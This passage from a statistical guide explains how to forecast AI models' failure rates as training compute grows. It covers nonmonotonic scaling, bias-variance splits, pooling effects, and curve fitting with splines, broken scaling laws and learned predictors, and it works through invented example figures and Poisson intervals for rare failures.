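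Plotting against training compute avoids this problem, but the test format still matters. CommonsenseQA performance was nonmonotonic in the study by Gadre and colleagues but improved cleanly in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. The first study used fewer answer choices, but the models also differed, so the format may not be the only reason. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

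Poor training of the small models can also hide a regular trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see the relationship between size and loss. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions for a larger model.

Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of random settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a model with 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The smaller model will often perform worse than it could, which exaggerates the improvement with scale. These experiments measured loss on ordinary text,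 so they do not establish whether better tuning would make any of the 28 irregular tasks regular.

### Fewer failures of a different kind

Even when the failure rate falls steadily, the kinds of failure can change. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate mistakes that a model makes consistently from those that vary between attempts. They usually ask a model the same question at least 30 times and average its answers. The bias is the distance between this average and the right answer, and the variance is how much individual answers scatter around the average. Then

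error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For Qwen3, a model family with up to 32 billion parameters, Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Error fell with model size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. The share of error due to inconsistency fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though they describe this trend as noisy. The groups differed because bias fell at a similar rate in all of them, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

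The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Hard questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total error | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Inconsistent share | 40% | 50% |

The larger model makes fewer consistent errors and fewer inconsistent ones. Inconsistent errors make up a larger share of its total only because consistent errors fell faster. So a rising share does not mean that inconsistent errors are becoming more frequent.

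The mix of consistent and inconsistent failures matters because retries reduce only the inconsistent ones. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. One always fails on the same 10%, while the other has an independent 10% chance of failing on any question. If a developer asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, the first model still fails 10% of the time, but the second fails 2.8% of the time. A curve fitted to the single-attempt failure rate cannot forecast this difference. A developer who plans to use retries should count consistent and inconsistent failures separately and fit a curve to each.

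### How much comes from the test

The shape of a trend can depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, all four tasks that still showed inverse scaling for PaLM became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, four tasks changed to steady improvement as models grew. On one of these, Redefine, the improvement appeared partly because the new prompt lowered the scores of small models.

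Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, finds a similar effect on standard tests. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. The average gap on these problems was 28.4 percentage points, or 1.34 times the typical spread in accuracy (Cohen's d).

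Hakim suspected that large models talk themselves into mistakes, and tested this by asking seven models for short answers to the 115 problems.

| | Usual prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small models' accuracy | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models' accuracy | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Gap | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

On two of the five tests, one of school maths problems and one of science questions, the large models overtook the small ones, but these reversals are based on only 13 and 11 problems. On BoolQ the gap grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that BoolQ questions need longer answers because they require combining information from several sentences.

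The 26-point gain for large models probably overstates the effect of brevity. Hakim chose the problems because small models had done better on them, and this selection guaranteed a positive gap. Some of the large models' errors were probably specific to the original prompt, and any new prompt would remove some of those while causing errors on other problems. Asking the same questions in different words, without limiting length, would show how much of the gain comes from brevity. The BoolQ result suggests changing the prompt does not always shrink the gap, but BoolQ is only one of five tests.

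The choice of models matters too. Hakim picked the large models partly because they tended to overthink, and calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below the study's threshold for large.

The experiment covered only the 115 selected problems. If short answers lowered large models' accuracy on the other 1,370 by just 2.2 points, the whole gain would be cancelled. The study is good reason to test several prompts before concluding that a trend has turned, but it doesn't show that short answers are better overall.

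### Pooling easy and hard questions

An overall failure rate can also hide changes of direction in the rates for different kinds of question. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model uses ten times the compute of the one before. The figures are failures per 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
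| Hard questions | 70 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| All questions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The total failure rate is flat for three models and then drops suddenly. But the rate on easy questions has already changed direction twice, and the rate on hard questions once. A developer who had only the first three models and looked at the total would conclude that compute makes no difference.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern in real data. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out among smaller models, and overall performance jumped once both were improving. Five other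 tasks showed the pattern to different degrees.

Some of the hard questions contain distractors. On a question about where heat *doesn't* flow from, small models gave the right answer the lowest average probability of the four options and favored an answer that would be right without the negation.

However, Wu and Lo sort questions by difficulty using the scores of the same smaller models that they then plot. Questions that those models got wrong for accidental reasons end up in the hard group, and larger models may do better on them simply because those reasons do not apply to them. This could explain part of the rise on hard questions. Using half of the small models to sort the questions and plotting only the other half would reduce the problem, provided the two halves do not share quirks.

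Pooling can also create a false turn if larger models face harder questions. This might happen because a developer replaces test questions that have become too easy, or because users give better models harder work.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 easy questions | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Failures per 100 hard questions | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Share of hard questions | 10% | 10% | 50% |
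| Failures per 100 questions overall | 24 | 14 | 22.5 |

Model C has the lowest failure rate on both kinds of question, yet its overall failure rate is higher than B's because more of its questions are hard. If only 10% were hard, as for the other two models, it would have 8.5 failures per 100. Its overall rate of 22.5 per 100 correctly measures how often it fails in its current use, but is unsuitable for judging the effect of more compute.

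If every model gets the same questions and the failure rate falls in both groups, the overall rate must fall too, so if the overall rate changes direction, at least one group got worse at some point. Whether it changes direction can also depend on each group's share of the questions. Suppose that as models grow, failures per 100 questions fall from 40 to 20 to 10 to 5 in one group and rise from 10 to 15 to 25 to 40 in the other. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate falls from 25 to 17.5, stays there for the next model, and then rises to 22.5. If the first group makes up 80% of the questions, the overall rate falls at every step, from 34 to 12.

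### Checks before fitting a curve

Plotting each model family as a separate line helps distinguish the effect of compute from differences in data, design and later training. McKenzie and colleagues found stronger inverse scaling on Resisting Correction in some models with extra training to follow instructions. If only the largest models in a dataset have had such training, the combined plot could change direction even if no single family's line does. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but below chance on Memo Trap, and these results are hard to place in a trend because the organisers did not know its training compute or whether it belonged in the same series as earlier GPT models. A change of direction that appears in only one family, or depends on a single model, needs to be confirmed in others.

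The analyst should also plot easy and hard items separately, using difficulty ratings from people or from models not in the plot. All models should face the same items. If they faced different items, the analyst can calculate each model's failure rate in each difficulty group and combine the rates using the same weights for every model. For a forecast of failures in deployment, the weights should match the share of each difficulty group expected in use.

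The analyst should compare scoring rules. Suppose four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55 to the right answer on a two-option question.

| Scoring rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure if the likelier answer is wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of failure if the model samples its answer | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Squared error, (1 − p)² | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

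The top row jumps suddenly, while the other two improve steadily. Which row to fit depends on how the system will choose its answers. If it always gives its likeliest answer, the failure rate follows the top row, and the other two are useful mainly as early warning of the jump. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, the middle row is the failure rate.

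## Choosing and fitting a curve for training compute

Once the plots show a shape, the analyst chooses a curve f(x) that can take that shape, fits it to data from existing models and extends it to the next model. Several curves often fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. In the invented example below, five models from one family attempt the same agent tasks. The developer wants to forecast the failure rate at 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest model so far.

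| Training compute (FLOP) | x | Runs that fail | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | −2 | 4% | −3.178 |
| 10²³ | −1 | 7% | −2.587 |
| 10²⁴ | 0 | 9% | −2.314 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 8% | −2.442 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 5% | −2.944 |

Here x is the number of decades (tenfold steps in compute) from 10²⁴ FLOP, so the forecast is at x = 4. These are the usual candidates for f(x), from least to most flexible. The notation (x − k)₊ means x − k when that is positive and 0 otherwise.

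| Curve | Formula for the log-odds | Parameters | Shapes | Past the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bx | 2 | Steady rise or fall | Keeps its slope |
| Quadratic | a + bx + cx² | 3 | One symmetric turn | Gets steeper and steeper |
| Fractional polynomial | a + bxᵖ + cx^q | 3, plus two chosen powers | One turn, which can be lopsided | The larger power takes over |
| Hinge | a + bx + c(x − k)₊ | 3, or 4 if the data also set k | One sharp turn | Keeps the slope of its last piece |
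| Restricted cubic spline | Cubic pieces that join smoothly at knots | One per knot, counting the end knots | More turns with more knots | Straight line |
| Penalised additive model | A spline with many pieces and a penalty on bending | In effect, from 2 up to the number of models | Any smooth shape | Straight line, under the usual penalty |
| Gaussian process | A random smooth function around an average | Average, spread, length scale and noise | Any smooth shape | Returns to the average |

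### The straight line and the quadratic

Because the x values are evenly spaced around zero, the least-squares line can be fitted with a few sums. Its intercept is the mean log-odds, −2.693. Its slope is the sum of x × log-odds divided by the sum of x², or 0.612 / 10 = 0.0612. At x = 4 the predicted log-odds are −2.693 + 4 × 0.0612 = −2.448, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.448) = 8.0%.

For the quadratic, the coefficient of x² is the sum of (x² − 2) × log-odds divided by the sum of (x² − 2)², which is −2.589 / 14 = −0.185. The curve is then

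f(x) = −2.3232 + 0.0612x − 0.1849x².

At x = 4 it reaches −2.3232 + 0.2446 − 2.9585 = −5.0371, or 0.65%.

A third option is to continue the recent trend. The log-odds of failure fell from −2.314 to −2.944 over the last hundredfold increase in compute, an average of 0.315 per tenfold increase. Another hundredfold increase at that slope gives log-odds of −3.575, or a failure rate of 2.7%.

The straight line misses the turn in the data. The quadratic and the continued slope both follow the observed fall, but their forecasts differ by a factor of four, at about 6,500 and 27,000 failures per million runs respectively. They differ because the quadratic keeps getting steeper, with a slope of −0.68 per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁶ FLOP and −1.42 at 10²⁸. The steepest fall between any two neighbouring models was 0.50, and there is no evidence in the data that the fall will keep accelerating.

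Least squares treats the five log-odds as equally precise. If the developer has the raw counts, a binomial fit is better because it weights each model by about np(1 − p), where n is the number of runs and p is the failure rate. It can also include a model with no failures, whose log-odds would be minus infinity.

### Fractional polynomials

A fractional polynomial replaces x and x² with other powers of x. *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors* lists the usual choices as −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 stands for ln x. If both powers are the same p, the second term becomes cxᵖ ln x. These powers give 8 curves with one power, each of which only rises or only falls, and 36 curves with two.

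The powers need a positive x, so suppose the analyst sets x to the number of factors of ten above 10²¹ FLOP, which puts the five models at 1 to 5. Powers 1 and 2 give the quadratic again. Powers 0.5 and 3 fit slightly better, but they lower the forecast from the quadratic's 0.65% to 0.39%. For most powers, the forecast also depends on the starting point, and the choice of 10²¹ is arbitrary.

Every AI model in the data affects the whole curve when we fit a fractional polynomial, so an unusual small model can change the forecast for large models. *Generalized Linear Models for Flexible Parametric Modeling of the Hazard Function* gives this as the reason fractional polynomials can be sensitive to extreme values.

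### Hinges, splines and where to put the knots

A hinge is two straight lines that meet at a knot. With the knot at 10²⁴ FLOP, least squares gives slopes of 0.460 before it and −0.337 after it, and a forecast of 2.8%. Fitting the knot as well moves it to about 10²⁴·³ and lowers the forecast to 1.9%. A knot at 10²⁵ gives a forecast of 1.3%, but the fit is clearly worse.

A restricted cubic spline, also called a natural cubic spline, turns smoothly. With end knots at m and M and one inner knot k, the formula in *A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates* becomes

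f(x) = a + bx + c[(x − k)₊³ − λ(x − m)₊³ − (1 − λ)(x − M)₊³], where λ = (M − k) / (M − m).

The weights λ and 1 − λ make the cubic and squared terms cancel beyond M, which leaves a straight line. With knots at 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the spline has three parameters, like the quadratic. Both curves fit the failure rates of all five models to within 0.2 percentage points. But beyond the data the spline has a constant slope of −0.51 per decade, so it forecasts 1.9%, about three times the quadratic's forecast.

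A curve with straight ends is usually the safer default. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) finds straight ends far more stable than higher-order polynomials for extrapolation. The forecast still depends on where the knots are placed, and moving the end knots in to 10²³ and 10²⁵ raises it to 2.3%.

*Restricted Cubic Splines* (Yang, 2026) describes a common convention of placing four knots at the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles of x. Five models are too few for that. *Comparing Approaches to Treatment Effect Estimation for Subgroups in Clinical Trials* (2016) uses a rule based on sample size: one knot at the median for up to 10 observations, two for 11 to 20, three for 21 to 30, and four for more than 30. For a curve against compute, the sample size is the number of models. A million more runs of the same five models would measure the curve's height at five points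 more precisely but would give no information about the curve between or beyond those points.

### Penalties and Gaussian processes

A penalised additive model avoids most decisions about knots by using more spline pieces than it needs and penalising bending. "Additive" means that the analyst can add a separate smooth curve for each further covariate, such as model age. *On semiparametric regression with O'Sullivan penalised splines* (2007) gives a common default of one inner knot for every four distinct values of x, up to 35 knots, and finds that their exact placement usually matters little.

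The strength of the penalty matters much more. A simple version, called Whittaker–Henderson smoothing, penalises the fitted values directly. If yᵢ are the observed log-odds and zᵢ the fitted ones, it minimises

Σ(yᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ Σ(zᵢ − 2zᵢ₊₁ + zᵢ₊₂)².

The second sum is zero for a straight line and grows as the curve bends. *Whittaker–Henderson smoothing revisited* (2023) extrapolates by solving the same problem with extra points that have no observations. The curve continues through these points in a straight line, because that adds nothing to the second sum. In the example, the forecast depends almost entirely on λ.

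| Penalty λ | Effective parameters | Forecast at 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 5 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Very large | 2 | 8.0% |

The effective number of parameters is the sum of how far each fitted value moves when its own observation moves by one unit. With many models, the analyst can estimate λ from the data. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), for example, treats the penalty as a prior distribution and infers its scale as part of the fit. With five models, the data constrain λ only weakly, so the analyst should report the forecast for several values of λ.

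A Gaussian process treats f as a random function. A typical version assumes that its values at x and x′ have covariance σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), so their correlation falls toward zero as x and x′ move apart, over a distance set by the length scale ℓ. Far beyond the data, the forecast returns to the average that the analyst specified, and its standard deviation rises to σ.

Suppose the average in the example is the mean log-odds, equivalent to 6.3%, and the curve passes exactly through all five models. With a length scale of one decade, the forecast at 10²⁸ FLOP is 5.9%, close to the average because that point is two length scales past the data. With a length scale of two decades, the forecast is 2.2%. The method is useful for showing uncertainty between models, but it is rarely sensible to expect much larger models to return to the average. The analyst can use a trend as the average instead,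 which means choosing one of the simpler curves first.

### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a curve specifically for AI performance. It starts from the power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by the same factor, and lets that factor change at one or more "breaks". With one break, the failure rate y at compute C is

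y = a + b C^(−c₀) × [1 + (C/d)^(1/s)]^(−c₁s).

The six parameters below are hand-picked to resemble the five models.

| Parameter | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Limit that the rate approaches if it keeps falling | 0 |
| b | Overall height | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ |
| c₀ | Slope before the break, with the sign reversed | −0.25 |
| c₁ | Change in slope at the break | 0.45 |
| d | Compute at the break | 10²⁴ FLOP |
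| s | Width of the break, with smaller values making it sharper | 1 |

Well before the break, C/d is tiny, so the square bracket is close to 1. The rate is approximately a + bC^0.25 and grows by a factor of 10^0.25 = 1.78 with each tenfold increase in compute. Well after the break, the bracket is close to (C/d)^(1/s), and raising it to the power −c₁s gives (C/d)^(−0.45). The combined exponent is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, so the rate falls by 37% with each tenfold increase. At the break, the bracket equals 2, which multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.45) = 0.73 and rounds off the peak.

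The resulting curve gives 3.9%, 6.6%, 9.0%, 7.4% and 4.9% for the five models, and 1.9% at 10²⁸ FLOP. But five models cannot determine six parameters, and each further break adds three more. The limit a is especially uncertain because, if the break is sharp, only the last two models lie on the final piece. A power law through their rates of 8% and 5% reaches 1.95% at 10²⁸ FLOP with a limit of 0, 2.75% with a limit of 2%, and 3.3% with a limit of 3%.

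The formula also has no upper bound, so if its last piece is rising, the predicted failure rate eventually exceeds 100%. An analyst can avoid this by fitting the same formula to the odds of failure instead of the rate.

Caballero and colleagues compared the broken neural scaling law with four simpler laws, mostly on curves of test error against the amount of training data. It extrapolated most accurately on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best law did so on 14% and 10%. It can also fit double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again.

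They also show its limits. On four-digit addition, error starts to fall steeply at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only with results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed results from at least 415. So a developer can't predict a sharp break that lies beyond its largest model, however many smaller models it trains.

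### Predictors trained on other curves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, train a neural network to extrapolate scaling curves. They generate 1.6 million artificial curves, some that only fall and others that fall, rise and fall again. The network learns to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part. A user can then enter real results and get a prediction without fitting anything. The method approximates Bayesian inference, with the mixture of artificial curves as the prior.

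The table shows typical extrapolation errors on four collections of real curves. The errors are root-mean-square differences in natural logarithms, so 0.03 means forecasts are typically about 3% too high or too low, and 2.4 means they are typically off by a factor of 11.

| Method | Image tasks | Language tasks | Large language model training | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a limit | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
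| Broken scaling law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Prior-fitted network | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Gaussian process | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.143 |
| Spline | 0.551 | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.238 |
| Polynomial | 3.98 | 1.31 | 2.57 | 2.42 |

The polynomial results are a strong reason not to extrapolate with general-purpose curves. The splines also did badly, but Lee and colleagues fitted them to raw errors rather than their logarithms, so a restricted spline on log-odds might do better. The broken law's extra flexibility helped on double descent but made it worse than a plain power law on large language model training.

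Some of the broken law's error comes from how users choose the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few points, but their code did not specify the procedure, so Lee and colleagues tried four versions. On double descent, the versions' errors ranged from 0.038, close to the network's 0.034, to 0.099.

In the artificial examples from the network's prior, every curve that is rising at the last observation later turns down. Lee and colleagues justify this by saying that real curves eventually do. The assumption would be risky for failures, because accuracy on four of the inverse scaling tasks kept getting worse up to the largest PaLM model. The network also does not forecast a rise after a steady fall, which Lee and colleagues consider too hard to predict, so it would give developers no warning of inverted-U scaling.

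*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor on real results from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. The predictor uses a model's accuracy over the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the model assigned to individual words of a validation text, to forecast accuracy for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Its 80% intervals contained the true value 77.6% of the time.

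Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage in this comparison by supplying each model's true future loss. Even so, the logistic and broken laws made errors about four times as large on model families unlike those used for fitting as on familiar ones. This supports fitting each family separately.

However, forecasting the rest of a training run is a different problem from forecasting a model 100 times larger. Also, an average error of two percentage points is small for accuracy on a general test but too large for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, an error of that size could produce a forecast of 3%, which is three times the true rate.

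### When to impose a direction or a bound

Sometimes the analyst knows something about the curve that five models cannot show. If the measured rate has to stay between limits L and U that are tighter than 0 and 100%, the analyst can fit

log((p − L) / (U − p)) = f(x).

For four-option questions, U might be 75%, the failure rate of random guessing. But this formula cannot represent models that do worse than chance, as some did on the inverse scaling tasks.

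A lower limit is often easier to justify. Suppose people check the five models' runs and find that the automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of good runs as failures. Refitting the quadratic with a lower limit of L = 1% raises the forecast of the measured rate from 0.65% to 1.3%. Most of that is grading error, and the forecast of real failures falls to 0.35%, which is the figure a developer needs to predict how often the product will fail.

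The analyst can also control the shape of a curve beyond the data. *A Unified Framework of Constrained Regression* (2014) does this by adding a very strong penalty to the outermost spline coefficients. Penalising the differences between neighbouring coefficients makes the curve flat there, which would hold the example at about 5%, while penalising changes in those differences makes it a straight line that can still slope.

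Expecting larger models to be safer is not enough reason to constrain the whole curve never to rise. In the example, the best non-increasing fit is flat at 6.7% for the first four models and then 5%, which hides the early rise and the peak of 9%. A direction is safe to impose when it follows from the definition. For example, the cumulative number of failures can never fall over time. Otherwise, the analyst should fit the curve with and without the constraint and report both forecasts.

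### Holding out the largest models

A curve's close fit to existing AI models is weak evidence for a forecast far beyond their training compute, and so is a good score on a standard criterion such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC). AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better. Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2020) explain in *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* that AIC approximates how well a curve would predict a new sample from the same population, which would not include an AI model trained with 100 times the compute.

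A better test is to fit each curve to the smaller models and compare its prediction for the largest with the observed failure rate, because the real forecast also extrapolates to larger models. Leaving out models at random mostly tests whether a curve can interpolate between models. The spline in the table has knots at both ends and the middle of the range used for fitting.

| Curve | 10²⁴ held out (true rate 9%) | 10²⁶ held out (true rate 5%) | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ held out: forecast for 10²⁶ (true rate 5%) |
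|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.8% | 11.8% | 19.8% |
| Quadratic | 8.8% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Spline | 9.4% | 6.8% | 12.7% |

With the middle model held out, the quadratic and the spline both predict its failure rate to within half a percentage point. With the two largest models held out, the quadratic's forecast is close, but the spline fails to predict the turn and forecasts more than twice the true rate.

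This result favours the quadratic, but not enough to settle on 0.65%. The invented rates are nearly quadratic between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the test can only check that range. The developer doesn't know whether the fall keeps accelerating after 10²⁶. Both tests also predict the same model's failure rate, so their successes are not independent. Past results from other model families would be more informative, because they would show which type of curve usually stays accurate over a hundredfold increase in compute.

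The compute gap between the fitted models and the held-out model should match the gap in the forecast. If the next model will use 100 times more compute than the largest so far, the analyst should fit the curve only to models that used at most 1/100 of the held-out model's compute. The analyst should also choose knots, penalties and the number of breaks without looking at any held-out model. After the test, the final fit should use every model, because the largest ones are the most informative about the next.

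### Averaging over curves

When several curves remain plausible, the analyst can average their forecasts. Sauerbrei and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to recommend one method of choosing among straight lines, fractional polynomials and splines, so an analyst who picks a single curve usually overstates how certain that choice is.

The forecast failure rate is 0.65% with the quadratic, 1.9% with the spline and 2.8% with the hinge whose knot is at 10²⁴ FLOP. The equally weighted average of these rates is 1.8%, or about 18,000 failures in a million runs. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.5%. Averaging the rates is the right way to estimate the expected number of failures, because that number is proportional to the rate. The analyst should also report the range, since a developer who can tolerate 10,000 failures but not 25,000 needs to know that either is possible.

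The data may support unequal weights. A common method makes each weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2). If each model in the example had 1,000 runs, this would give the straight line almost no weight and split the rest about 51% to 49% between the quadratic and the spline. That is enough to exclude the straight line, which misses the turn, but not to choose between the other two curves, whose forecasts differ threefold. Calculating AIC from the least-squares residuals of the five points alone would be a mistake. It would give the quadratic over 90% of the weight because that curve passes a fraction of a percentage point closer to the points, a difference far smaller than the sampling error.

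Weights based on held-out errors suit the purpose better, but they are also mostly noise when only one or two models are held out. A mixture can include outside knowledge too. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of failure will push the rate to 15%, the average rises from 1.8% to 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.1%.

The prior-fitted network gives some evidence that mixing curve types helps. Lee and colleagues trained versions of it on two types of falling curve, separately and together. On image tasks, the single-type versions had errors of 0.064 and 0.050, and the mixed version had an error of 0.038. The mixed version was also better on both collections of language model curves. But averaging cannot help much when every curve in the mixture has the wrong shape, and on double descent the mixed version did worse than one of the single-type versions.

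### Replacing compute on the horizontal axis

Training compute is a convenient covariate because a developer knows it before training starts. Using it as the only covariate assumes that data, design and later training either stay the same or change with compute in the same way as before. Two replacements for compute relax this assumption but add others.

Pretraining loss, measured on validation text as in the study by Lourie and colleagues, lets the analyst compare models that used their compute with different efficiency. The analyst must then assume that two models with the same loss fail equally often. But the loss is an average over many words, and Hu and colleagues point out that models with different strengths can reach the same average. The choice of validation text can also change the curve, as it did for HellaSwag.

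A forecast then has two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to failures, and each adds error. Changing the axis from compute to loss can matter even if the first step is perfect. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is 1.0 for the smallest of the five models and shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Removable loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
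| 10²⁵ | 0.343 | −2.442 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.240 | −2.944 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.118 | ? |

Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the log-odds of failure fall by 0.502 while the loss falls by 0.103, a slope of 4.88. Extending this line to a loss of 0.118 gives log-odds of −3.54, or a failure rate of 2.8%. Fitting a straight line to the same two models against log compute instead gives 1.9%. The forecast against loss is higher because each further tenfold increase in compute removes less loss. Under that forecast, a model with no removable loss would still fail 1.6% of the time.

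The second replacement is a capability index, a single score that combines results from many tests. It can reflect improvements in data, design and later training that compute and pretraining loss leave out, and analysts can include models whose compute is secret. Using it means assuming that one score captures everything about a model that affects the failure in question. This is plausible for mistakes on difficult tasks but less so for harmful answers, because a developer can train two equally capable models to refuse very different requests.

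The tests behind the index should not include the failures being forecast, or the curve will partly predict failures from themselves. Measurement error in the index also flattens the fitted slope. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across models and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope of a fitted straight line shrinks to 25 / (25 + 4) = 86% of its true size on average. The developer still has to forecast the next model's index score, usually from compute.

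The analyst can test these axes the same way as the curves, by holding out the largest models. For a fair comparison, each forecast should use only what the developer would have known before training those models, so the loss or index score must also be forecast. An axis that works well only with the actual loss or score can help explain failure rates once a model exists, but it can't help the developer decide whether to train one.

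## How many failures and models are needed

For serious failures, a developer often has to estimate a rate from a handful of events or from none. Suppose an agent completes N independent test runs without a failure. If its failure rate is r, the chance of that result is e^(−rN). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/N.

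After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 (the rule of three). An agent that fails at that rate would pass the same test one time in 20, and would fail about 3,000 times in its first 10 million runs after release.

In a Bayesian calculation, too, a failure-free period is weak evidence that a much longer one will follow. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failures, the chance of a further period t without failures is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). So after 10,000 runs without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10 million is only 0.1%.

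Once failures occur, the analyst can calculate an exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of failures, μ. For k observed failures, the lower end is the μ at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the μ at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. With one failure, the lower end solves 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 and the upper end solves e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025.

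| Failures seen | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 220 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

The usual approximation, k ± 1.96√k, gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.96 to 2.96 for one failure, with an impossible negative lower limit and an upper limit that is far too low.

### The cost of detecting a bend

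It takes many more failures to establish the shape of a curve than to show that the rate is above zero. Suppose three models, evenly spaced in log compute, have equal exposure and produce a, b and c failures. The second difference of their log rates is

D = ln a − 2 ln b + ln c.

The exposure cancels out. D is zero if the log rates lie on a straight line, negative if the middle model's log rate is above that line and positive if it is below.

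A Poisson count with mean μ has variance μ. Taking the logarithm divides small deviations by μ, so the variance of the log count is about μ/μ² = 1/μ. Doubling the middle term quadruples its variance, which gives

variance of D ≈ 1/a + 4/b + 1/c.

To be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate of D has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to be that far from zero 80% of the time, the true D has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.

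If the rate doubles and then halves, the expected counts are n, 2n and n. D is −2 ln 2 = −1.386 and its variance is 4/n. Setting 1.386 equal to 2.80 × √(4/n) gives n = 16.3, or about 65 failures across the three models. If the rate instead rises and falls by a factor of 1.25, D is −0.446 and its variance is 5.2/n, so n must be 205, or about 665 failures in total.

| Factor by which the rate changes and changes back | Failures needed if it rises, then falls | Failures needed if it falls, then rises |
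|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 102 |
| 1.5 | 195 | 254 |
| 1.25 | 665 | 772 |
| 1.1 | 3,770 | 4,020 |

Detecting a dip takes more runs than detecting a peak because the middle model, whose log rate counts double, has the fewest failures. If the rate halves and then doubles, the best split gives the middle model 2.8 times as many runs as each of the others and needs 22% fewer runs in total than an equal split.

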